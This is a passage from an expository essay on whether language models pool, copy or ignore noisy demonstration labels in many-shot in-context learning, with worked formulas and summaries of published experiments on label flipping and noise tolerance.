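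Bertsch and colleagues found better evidence of copying when they checked whether models use their whole window. They put the test queries themselves among the demonstrations, with their labels. With 100 demonstrations, Llama 2 with a 4,000-token window gave the label in the prompt 98% of the time, averaged over BANKING77 and Clinic-150, a dataset with 151 intents. On new queries with a full window, its accuracy was only 56% on BANKING77 and 61% on Clinic-150. The extra 40 points or so must come almost entirely from one identical message, so models can find a single demonstration among a hundred and give it decisive weight. They probably also reproduced some of BANKING77's own wrong labels. But an exact repeat is the easiest case, and the one that induction heads handle best, so a differently worded complaint about the same missing top-up may get far less weight.

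### How a copier makes mistakes

Suppose a model always gives the label of the closest demonstration. It can go wrong because that demonstration really belongs to another intent, which happens with some probability $m$, or because its label is wrong. With random label noise and many labels,

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-m)(1-\varepsilon)$$

Adding demonstrations reduces $m$, since the closest one gets closer, but doesn't change $\varepsilon$. Once $m$ is near zero, the copier's error rate stays at about $\varepsilon$, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

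A copier loses more points to wrong labels as a longer prompt raises its clean score. At 10% noise, a copier that would score 60% with clean labels scores 54%, a loss of 6 points. If a longer prompt raises its clean score to 90%, its noisy score is 81%, a loss of 9 points. An experimenter who measures robustness in points lost would find that the copier gets more fragile as the prompt grows, although it always loses 10% of its clean score.

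A model may also take a majority vote among a fixed number $k$ of close demonstrations. If there are two labels and the neighbours' true labels match the query's, the model's error rate is the chance that most of the $k$ labels shown are wrong. Increasing $N$ cannot lower the error below this rate. The table gives the rate for four values of $k$. The last column also applies to a model that pools all the demonstrations in a prompt of 101.

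| Noise rate | Closest 1 | Closest 5 | Closest 25 | 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% | practically zero |
| 30% | 30% | 16.3% | 1.75% | practically zero |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 40.7% | 31% | 16% |

As noise rises, the accuracy of a model that copies the single closest example falls in a straight line, while a pooling model's accuracy stays flat for a long way and then drops steeply as the noise nears one half. The difference is clear between the first and last columns, but the decline is already curved with five neighbours. At 10% random noise, a model that copies from the closest five makes fewer than one extra error per hundred queries, too few to distinguish it from a model that pools everything. Distinguishing them would take something like 30% or 40% noise.

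The difference in accuracy between pooling and copying is larger when there are many labels and the noise is uniform. At 70% noise, a model that pools 19 demonstrations per intent is still correct about 96% of the time, while a model that copies the label of the single most similar example would be correct at most about 30% of the time.

### A scale from one to N

Models needn't take an equal vote among exactly $k$ neighbours. More generally, suppose that demonstration $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, that the weights add up to one, and that the label with the most total weight wins. The effective number of examples is

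$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} w_i^2}$$

$k_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if one demonstration has all the weight and $N$ if all $N$ demonstrations have equal weight. Five demonstrations with a weight of 0.2 each give a $k_{\text{eff}}$ of 5.

The formula comes from asking how much random wrong labels disturb a weighted vote. In a two-label task, score each correct label +1 and each wrong one −1. The weighted total has an average of $1-2\varepsilon$ and a variance of

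$$4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sum_i w_i^2 = \frac{4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{k_{\text{eff}}}$$

which is the variance of an equal vote among $k_{\text{eff}}$ demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality carries over in the same way, with $k_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $N$:

$$P(\text{weighted vote wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-2\,k_{\text{eff}}\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2\right)$$

So $k_{\text{eff}}$ measures where a model stands between copying and pooling, and the model's tolerance of random noise rises with prompt length only if $k_{\text{eff}}$ does. If a model relies on its five closest demonstrations, its error has a floor that longer prompts don't lower. A model that relies on the closest tenth of the prompt also prefers similar examples, but its $k_{\text{eff}}$ grows in proportion to $N$. It would therefore become more tolerant, as a pooling model does, but would need ten times as many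 demonstrations for the same effect.

At the upper end, an equal vote over all 200 labels would give the same answer to every query in a task like the bank's. A model that votes has to concentrate its weight on the 20 or so messages with the query's intent, so its useful $k_{\text{eff}}$ is at most about 20. A model that fits a predictor can also use messages with other intents, but its weights can then be negative, so $k_{\text{eff}}$ describes it less well.

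With softmax weights, a model can fall anywhere between pooling its demonstrations and copying the closest one. Each weight is proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the demonstration's similarity to the query and $\beta$ sets how sharply attention favours similar demonstrations. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal, and at very high values the closest demonstration gets nearly all the weight. In the earlier example, the mislabelled message had a similarity of 1 and 18 correctly labelled ones had 0.5 each. If we ignore the rest of the prompt, the correct label wins when $18e^{\beta/2} > e^{\beta}$, so the model answers correctly for $\beta$ below $2\ln 18$, or about 5.8, and copies the mistake above that.

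Training may set this sharpness. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) studies a softmax attention unit trained on prompts containing regression problems. The unit learns to average the outputs of demonstrations within a certain distance of the query, and this window gets wider if the training problems have noisier labels or functions that change more gradually. Linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues used, can't adapt this way. If large language models behave similarly, which is far from certain, their place on the scale depends partly on how noisy the patterns in their training text were.

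Work on the internal mechanism doesn't settle where that place is. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that a model labelling sentences from about a dozen demonstrations turns them into a key-value memory. In such a memory, how well a query matches a stored key determines how strongly the stored value comes back. This would suit copying labels, but the memory can return either one label or a blend of many. The study also leaves out tasks with many classes, such as the bank's.

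### One near-duplicate

For a single query, $k_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't always show whether one demonstration dominates the vote. If one demonstration has half the weight and the other 199 share the rest equally, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is just under 4, about the same as for four equal votes. But a wrong label with half the total weight will nearly always win, while only one wrong label among four equal votes loses three to one.

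Suppose a near-duplicate of the query has weight $w$ and the wrong label, in a task with two labels. The remaining weight, $1-w$, is spread over many relevant demonstrations, of which a share $1-\varepsilon$ have correct labels. The correct label then gets $(1-w)(1-\varepsilon)$ of the weight on average, and it loses when this is less than one half. Solving for $w$, the answer flips when

$$w > \frac{\tfrac12-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

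The threshold is 0.44 at 10% noise, 0.29 at 30% and 0.17 at 40%. It falls because more of the other examples have the same wrong label as the near-duplicate.

With many labels and scattered errors, those other wrong labels help it much less. The near-duplicate then has to outweigh the correct label on its own, and the threshold is $(1-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, or 0.47 at 10% noise. Both formulas assume that all the remaining weight goes to demonstrations with the query's true intent. If only half of it does and the rest is scattered over other intents, a weight of 0.31 is enough to flip the answer. In the bank's prompt, the message "I topped up an hour ago and my balance hasn't moved" could therefore mislead the model with less than a third of the weight, even though the model also uses all the other messages.

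### Tasks where similar examples are enough

A more moderate form of the copying view says that models depend on similar examples for some tasks and not for others. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, ManyICLBench, on this distinction. To sort the tasks, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, using BM25 to measure similarity, and compared the scores. Their sample learning ratio is the average over seven prompt lengths $l$, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

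$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{\text{score without the least similar 10\%}}{\text{score without the most similar 10\%}}$$

If a model scores 80 without the least similar demonstrations and 64 without the most similar, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that it makes little difference which demonstrations are removed.

Across six models, the ratio was high for BANKING77, Clinic-150 and a set of questions with 50 fine-grained types, and lower for classifying relations between people in dialogues. It was close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks, but higher for one reasoning task, naming a geometric shape from the code that draws it. The benchmark calls the five tasks with higher ratios "similar-sample learning" and eleven of the others "all-sample learning".

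A high ratio could come from pooling as well as from copying a few neighbours. With 77 intents, the average intent accounts for only 1.3% of the demonstrations, so removing the closest 10% could remove every example with the right label, and a model that pools would then fail too. Zou and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the similar demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification tasks still had the highest ratios, and this held for a second measure of similarity, but the loss in accuracy was smaller. So part of the original effect came from missing labels and part from similarity itself. The remaining effect is good evidence that close examples count for more than distant ones, but it doesn't show how many close examples the model uses.

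They also tested prompts that kept only the closest 10% of the examples. On BANKING77 and Clinic-150, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with these as with the full prompt, and at 64,000 tokens the difference disappeared. But by the paper's count, a 64,000-token prompt holds about 2,700 BANKING77 examples, so the closest tenth still contains 270, while the average intent has only 35 in the full prompt. The model could have pooled every example with the right intent and given the same answers, so this result is consistent with a $k_{\text{eff}}$ of either 1 or 35.

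A ratio near 1 may mean that the model uses all the demonstrations or that it hardly uses any. Qwen2 72B had an average score of 48.0 on the all-sample tasks with both 1,000 and 64,000 tokens of demonstrations, while its score on the similar-sample tasks rose from 36.4 to 77.5. To check whether the demonstrations were helping, Zou and colleagues filled the longer prompts of Llama 3.1 70B with repeats of the same few demonstrations. Its scores on the mathematics and summarisation tasks were lower than with new demonstrations, so new examples evidently help there. Repeats did not lower its scores on multiple-choice science questions and word sorting, so "all-sample learning" is a misleading name for those two tasks.

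### A few similar examples among many random ones

Dissimilar demonstrations in a long prompt may help a model, which they would not do if it only copied from the most similar ones. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think so in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. They built prompts of 50 to 200 demonstrations for two Gemini models. Each prompt included the 20 demonstrations most similar to the query. The rest were the same for every query, so the model could process them once and reuse the result. These were either a random sample or a varied set chosen by clustering.

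The mixed prompts matched or outperformed prompts made up entirely of similar examples, and with 200 demonstrations they took about a tenth of the computation. On the question-type dataset, performance barely improved after the first 50 examples when they were chosen by similarity, but it was still improving at 200 when they were chosen at random. So most of the benefit of similarity comes from the closest few dozen examples at most.

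This fits the copying view, but on MetaTool, a task about choosing software tools, prompts full of similar examples did no better than prompts with no examples. Random examples did help, and a mixture of the two beat random examples alone. A model that copied only the most similar examples wouldn't gain from random ones. The model may be learning from the random examples which answers are possible, or what kind of answer the task requires, and it could learn either even if many labels didn't match their messages. The mixed prompts also place the similar examples nearest the query, because only the start of a prompt can be reused, so position may explain some of their effect.

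Other studies find that the choice of demonstrations matters even when it ignores the query. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses one fixed set for a whole task, picking demonstrations that would together push a small model in the same direction as the full training set. With 4 to 128 demonstrations, these sets beat random ones by an average of 4% on two models of about 70 billion parameters. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that Wan and colleagues found that a small number of influential demonstrations can match a full many-shot prompt. Both findings are some evidence against the idea that every example contributes about equally. But they don't clearly support copying, because a more representative set would help a model that pools its examples and would also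 give a model that copies a close match for more queries.

Golchin and colleagues' results for small pools are more relevant. When a task had only 100 examples available, they drew the similar demonstrations and the others separately, so some examples appeared twice in a prompt of 100. With the right proportion of similar demonstrations, these prompts performed about 3% to 6% better than prompts that used each example once. Repeating an example adds no information, but it can increase that example's share of the weight.

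On the moderate view, then, a model gives a total weight $w$ to a small group of close demonstrations and the rest to everything else relevant. The threshold for a near-duplicate applies to the group's total weight. If five close messages together have more than 0.44 of the weight in a two-label task with 10% noise elsewhere, giving all five the wrong label should flip the answer, however long the prompt is. If their share shrinks as demonstrations are added, the five wrong labels should no longer flip the answer once the prompt is long enough.

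## The view that models lean on what they already know and use labels little

A language model could probably sort many of the bank's messages without any examples, because a label such as "top up failed" already describes the messages that belong under it. On the third view, models get most of their answers this way. The examples show the model its task, the available labels and the format of an answer, and it hardly matters whether any one message has the right label.

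A model that answers from prior knowledge and ignores the labels would look robust to wrong labels at any noise rate, so robustness alone is not evidence of pooling. Even partial reliance on the prior can mislead an experimenter. Suppose that, on a two-label task, a model gets 70% of queries right from its prior and copies the closest example's label for the other 30%. If 30% of the labels are wrong, it makes mistakes on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of all queries. An equal vote among nine examples would be wrong on 9.9% of queries, and a vote among eleven on 7.8%. An experimenter who estimated the number of voting examples from the error rate would therefore conclude that the model uses about ten per query, although it never uses more than one.

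### Random labels that cost almost nothing

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known evidence for this view in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced every label in the prompt with one drawn at random from the allowed labels. They used 26 datasets and six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

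They also varied the number of examples, using nine of the datasets and two of the smaller models, MetaICL (774 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points across the prompt lengths they tried, except for classification with four examples, where the drop was 4.4 points. Min and colleagues attributed that exception to high variance. Accuracy barely rose beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. They reasoned that a few examples are enough to show the format and the list of labels, and that more data would mainly help a model learn which inputs go with which labels.

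Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

However, a model that pools could give much the same result with random labels if it has a strong prior. Suppose that in the two-label task from the discussion of pooling, rule A is now the ordinary meaning of the labels and rule B swaps them. If the model assumes 10% noise, each label multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one rule or the other. Random labels favour neither rule on average, but by chance more of them usually fit one rule than the other. The table shows how often this margin is large enough to make the model adopt rule B.

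| Random labels in the prompt | Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for rule A | Prior odds of 1,000,000 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 41.2% |

With the stronger prior, 16 random labels do about as little harm as Min and colleagues found, while 1,000 would leave the model close to guessing. So a small loss at 16 shots says little about what happens in a many-shot prompt. (A model that worked out from the prompt that the labels were random could discount them and keep to its prior at any length.)

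Prompts in which every label is wrong are more informative. On a two-label task, 16 wrong labels would make the pooling model in the table reverse its answers completely, even with the stronger prior. Min and colleagues also tested prompts with only wrong labels. MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement that correctly labelled examples bring in classification, and all of it on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10% of its performance in classification. These two models used the labels little, at least with 16 examples. MetaICL is a special case because its developers had trained it further on in-context tasks, which Min and colleagues think taught it to disregard how inputs and labels are paired.

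### How much a wrong label costs

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over datasets hides large differences between them. They proposed two measures. The first, sensitivity, is the slope $\beta_1$ of a straight line fitted to accuracy $y$ against the share of correct labels $s$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Across 17 classification datasets, the line relating accuracy to the share of correct labels rose from 29% when every label was wrong to 60% when every label was correct, a slope of about 0.31. The slope for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the latter for a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by up to 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones.

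The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, is the share of the benefit from demonstrations that disappears when the labels are random:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with correct labels and 65% with random ones, random labels lose 5 of the 20 points gained. The ratio is 0.25, so a quarter of the benefit depends on the labels being right.

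Part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from method. Several of their main classification results use the "channel" method, which scores the probability of the message given each label instead of the probability of each label given the message. Yoo and colleagues found that this method lowers sensitivity. They also found that the models could barely do the task on the datasets with sensitivity below 0.1. A model that is close to guessing will look robust to wrong labels because it has little accuracy to lose.

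Sensitivity measures how much labels matter, but it can't distinguish pooling from copying. On a two-label task, a model that ignores labels has a slope of 0, and one that always copies a perfectly matched neighbour has a slope of 1. If a model pools many examples, its accuracy jumps from near zero to near 100% as the share of correct labels passes 50%. But a straight line fitted to its accuracy at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% correct labels still has a slope of 1.2 and an $R^2$ of 0.9. The lines that Yoo and colleagues fitted had $R^2$ values of 0.81 to 0.86, so a good straight-line fit doesn't count against pooling.

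Accuracy can also stay the same while the model assigns much lower probability to its answers. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probability that models gave to the correct label, at every prompt length up to the limit of the context window. With Llama 2 70B, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.51 on film reviews and by 0.80 on news topics, which means the typical probability of the correct label fell by 40% and 55%. Random labels made this model's predictions worse on all nine tasks, though on one paraphrase task the typical probability fell by only 4%.

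Kossen and colleagues found that the harm grows with prompt length and model size. This fits the table above and helps explain why Min and colleagues, who mostly used 16 examples and had only one model above 20 billion parameters, saw so little harm.

They then asked the models which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task no model could know from training. Llama 2 learned it from the examples and improved with more of them. Of all the models tested, only the small Falcon-7B-Instruct failed to beat guessing. Since the prior was no help here, the models that beat guessing must have used the labels.

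### Recognising a task and learning one

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure separately two things that models can do with a prompt's examples. In task recognition, the model works out from the inputs and the list of labels which familiar task this is, then answers from what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new link between inputs and labels. Pan and colleagues measured recognition by using random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols unrelated to the task. They found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt.

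On 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels was well above guessing even for small models. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with larger models or more examples, up to 32. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, accuracy started lower but rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT, an open model from Meta, did about as well with symbols as with ordinary labels. Accuracy with symbols rose more slowly for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder than judging sentiment.

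Pan and colleagues accept that what they call "learning" could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model links a symbol to a concept it already has, such as positive sentiment. The distinction between learning and recognition matters less for a test with noisy labels, because the model still has to infer the link from the labels in the prompt.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per class, and scored the answers by the original labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. If it had followed the flipped labels as well as the original ones, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so its prior still had some influence. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat, and that of the original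 GPT-3 models fell to chance but no lower.

Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on their priors. With every label flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never dropped below guessing. The same training also made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". These two abilities may interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognizing a known task and learning a new one from examples compete while a model trains, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

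Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp line between large and small models. In their tests, models of every size learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing. Wei and colleagues used only 100 test queries per dataset and reported accuracy, which misses smaller shifts in probability. In both sets of results, labels matter more to larger models, so the findings from 2022 are a poor guide to current models.

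### Recent results with small models

Small open models still depend heavily on the ordinary meanings of labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Task | No examples | Eight with correct labels | Eight with inverted labels |
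| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine what a model already knows and can't change what a label means to it. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one. Those two labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model.

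The accuracy figures, however, suggest that labels strongly affect the model's answers on film reviews. One inverted example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. With eight, where the experiment stopped, the model followed the inverted rule 52.6% of the time, although the instruction in the same prompt asked for the ordinary sentiment. The results on duplicate questions fit the third view better, because eight examples with wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points. Those examples probably corrected something other than the link between input and label, such as a bias towards one answer.

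Flipped labels also hurt in-context learning on other tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swaps "yes" and "no" on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In-context learning performed badly with the swapped labels, while methods that changed the model's weights performed much better.

Which labels appear in the prompt can also matter, apart from whether they are correct. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Liu tested six base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and fell to 0% when the "dog" label was changed to "cat".

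These numbers understate overall accuracy because Liu scored only the queries whose right answer was missing from the examples. Including the cat queries, which the models got right trivially, would put accuracy near one half. Even so, a model that relied on its prior would have answered "dog" to the queries Liu scored, as the models mostly did without examples. Random labels did far less harm. With four animals to choose from, three of the models scored 45 to 73% with random labels and 0% with identical ones.

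Liu attributes this to models treating the labels in the prompt as the complete list of possible answers. When the examples had five different nonsense words as labels, the models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". It is hard to say what this implies for pooling and copying, since a model shown eight examples labeled "cat" would answer "cat" under either. Liu tried doubling the examples to 16 in only one model, which had a billion parameters, and its accuracy stayed at 0%. No one seems to have tested the effect in prompts with hundreds of examples, or in models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

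Models other than transformers also use labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the random-label experiment with seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, two were state-space models and two were hybrids. State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. On 16 datasets adapted from those of Min and colleagues, accuracy changed considerably with the share of correct labels.

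When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples made the models worse. When three quarters were correct, adding examples improved five of the seven, mostly within the first eight examples. All seven also learned tasks whose labels had been consistently changed. Similar accuracy curves are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because a state-space model's errors followed much the same pattern even though it can't look up a single demonstration as an attention head can.

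The third view still has supporters. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two audio-language models performed about as well on one of three tasks after the labels of the audio examples were shuffled, and followed the required format just as well. The paper concludes that examples help such models mainly by showing the possible labels and the output format. But shuffling clearly harmed speech recognition, where the "label" is a transcript, and one of the two models also got worse on the third task as examples were added.

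### When enough examples overcome the prior

Most of these experiments stopped at 32 examples or fewer. The best evidence that models use labels in the many-shot range comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who rotated the sentiment labels of financial news sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned the rotated labels when given enough examples, and its accuracy followed a similar curve when they replaced the labels with the letters A, B and C. The model's confidence first fell and then rose steeply to about the level it had with the ordinary labels. This is what we'd expect if evidence from the examples first cancels the model's prior and then outweighs it.

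Kossen and colleagues had expected otherwise. When they flipped the labels, the models' predictions levelled off at a lower certainty than with ordinary labels. They thought more examples were unlikely to close the gap, but couldn't test this because their prompts already filled the context window. The two results concern different models, so prompt length may not be the only reason they differ, but the claim that examples can never fully overcome a prior no longer looks right.

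Bigelow and colleagues saw the same reversal on the same sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, within their limit of 128 examples. The reversal took substantially more examples than adopting a persona did. This result is also relevant to Krishna Kumar's conclusion, because he tested the instruction-tuned version of this model with at most eight examples.

Every label in the relabelling prompts followed the new rule, so the curve shows how many consistent examples it takes to outweigh a model's prior. It doesn't show how much label noise the model could tolerate along the way.

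*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares two sets of partly wrong labels in many-shot prompts. One set comes from the paper's method, which has a model label a dataset itself. The researchers made the other by randomly corrupting the correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the model's own. With Llama base models, the randomly corrupted labels always gave substantially worse results.

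Since both sets had the same noise rate, the models must have been using the labels, and which ones were wrong made a difference. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. A wrong label that the model would have given anyway may do little extra harm, whereas a random error pulls it away from an answer it would have got right. In real data like the bank's, if the clerk and the model tend to mislabel the same messages, the clerk's mistakes will do less damage than random noise at the same rate, and the model will look more robust than it is.

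### Taking the prior out of the test

To find out whether a model pools or copies, an experimenter has to stop it from answering without the labels. In the bank's prompt, the simplest way to do this is to replace the ten intent names with ten arbitrary symbols, assigned afresh for each prompt, as Pan and colleagues did. Without examples, the model could then average at most 10% accuracy. The model that copied one neighbour for 30% of queries and used its prior for the rest would now have to get all its answers from the labels. If it copied every time, its error rate at 30% noise would rise from 9% to about 30%, which would no longer resemble the error rate of a vote among ten.

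Arbitrary labels work well as a neutral starting point. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse. The main drawback of arbitrary labels is some loss of accuracy. Wei and colleagues found this loss very small for large models, but in one setting of *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, meaningful labels performed considerably better than arbitrary ones at every number of examples. The noisy prompts therefore need to be compared with clean prompts that use the same arbitrary labels, not the ordinary names.

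Given Liu's results, every symbol should also appear in the prompt with at least a few correct examples. If corrupting the labels removed a symbol altogether, the model might fail because that answer no longer appeared to be an option, and the failure would not show how the model weighs its examples.

Replacing label names with symbols doesn't remove all of the model's prior knowledge. It can still recognize that two messages about missing top-ups belong together, and only has to learn that their symbol is, say, "F". A new task, such as telling two private writers apart, removes more of that knowledge because the model has to learn the groups themselves. But such tasks are hard, and a model that barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose when labels are wrong. Its robustness is therefore informative only if its accuracy with clean labels is well above guessing.

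## Does tolerance of wrong labels grow with the number of examples?

To see whether tolerance grows, divide a model's accuracy on a prompt with some wrong labels by its accuracy on an equally long prompt with none:

$$R(N,\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{accuracy with } N \text{ examples at noise rate } \varepsilon}{\text{accuracy with } N \text{ correct examples}}$$

If a model copies the label of the closest example, $R$ stays near $1-\varepsilon$ at every prompt length. If it pools, $R$ rises towards 1 as $N$ grows, provided the noise rate is below the ceiling for that kind of noise. To measure this, an experimenter has to vary $N$, vary $\varepsilon$, and report the accuracy with correct labels at each length, and hardly any study does all three.

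Wang, Tse and Zhu varied both the number of examples and the share of wrong labels, in small models with short prompts. They found that extra examples help when most labels are correct. This is consistent with pooling, but a model that copies the closest example would show the same pattern if it relied less on its prior as that example got closer to the query.

### Hidden functions with borrowed answers

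In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment that varies both the number of examples and how many of them have wrong labels. They showed models input-output pairs from a hidden function and asked for the output for a new input. One function counts the steps needed to reduce a number to zero by halving it when it is even and subtracting one when it is odd, so the input 68,037 gives 23.

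The functions come from introductory programming exercises. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a program that generated inputs for 20,000 examples and ten slightly harder test queries. An answer counted only if it matched the true output exactly. The noise test used 300 functions, so each condition had 3,000 queries. The 15 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

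Prompts had 64, 256 or 1,024 examples, and the share of wrong ones took seven values from 1/64 to 3/4. To make an example wrong, Yan and colleagues replaced its output with the function's output for another input, drawing again if the two outputs matched. For example, the number 68,037 might appear with the answer 17, which is correct for a different number. They also varied the warning, giving none, stating that "a small portion" of the examples were incorrect, or stating the exact number of incorrect examples.

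When fewer than 1/8 of the examples were wrong, accuracy fell only slightly, and Yan and colleagues call it "decent" even at 3/4. Warning the models about wrong examples made no significant difference for most of them. The vaguer warning, which described the wrong examples as a small portion, was misleading at the higher error rates, but giving the exact count didn't help either. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception. It often refused to answer because it took the final input for incomplete data, and it refused less often when warned about errors, so its improvement probably had little to do with handling wrong examples.

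At a given error rate, the number of examples made no significant difference, except for o1-mini with 1,024 examples. The text of the paper doesn't say whether o1-mini did better or worse in that case. Taken at face value, the results show that making the prompt 16 times longer did not make these models more tolerant of wrong labels.

### How a few votes can survive three quarters of errors

A model that copied the output of one similar example would keep about a quarter of its clean accuracy when three quarters of the examples were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 62% with 64 correct examples, would drop to about 15%. Yan and colleagues give the noisy accuracies only in charts, but they describe them as "decent", which is unlikely to mean 15%. The result is therefore evidence against copying a single example. It is not strong evidence, because copying would work poorly on this benchmark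 even with correct examples. Most outputs have to be computed, and the correct output for one input is usually wrong for a similar input.

A model also doesn't need to pool the whole prompt to tolerate errors in 3/4 of the labels. The borrowed outputs are scattered, so they rarely agree on any one wrong answer. Suppose several relevant examples each vote for an answer and no two wrong votes agree. The correct answer then wins if it has at least two votes, and ties with all the wrong answers if it has only one. The table shows how often such a vote fails, with ties broken at random.

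| Examples that vote | Error with half of them wrong | Error with three quarters wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| 20 | practically zero | 2.3% |
| 64 | practically zero | practically zero |

With twenty votes, the correct label wins nearly every time even when three quarters of the labels are wrong. In *MIR-Bench* the examples support rules rather than single answers, but the arithmetic is similar. If 48 of 64 examples are wrong, the true function still fits 16, while an unrelated function would fit less than one on average if there were 100 equally common outputs. With 1,024 examples and the same error rate, the true function fits 256 and an unrelated one about 10. Either margin is enough to identify the true function, so a model that can produce it as a candidate doesn't need the longer prompt.

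Functions with few possible outputs are harder. With three equally common outputs, the ceiling for uniform noise is 67%, so even perfect pooling would fail when 3/4 of the labels are wrong. The benchmark removes the worst cases by excluding functions in which one output accounts for at least half the examples. The errors would also have been much more damaging if they had all come from one alternative function, because that function would have fitted 48 examples while the true function fitted 16.

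### Little room left after 64 examples

Accuracy with correct examples shows how much there was to gain. Yan and colleagues report it for six models as a difference from another method's scores, and adding the differences back gives these figures:

| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 55.2% |
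| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3% | 40.2% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 35.6% |
| Average | 46.7% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 46.2% |

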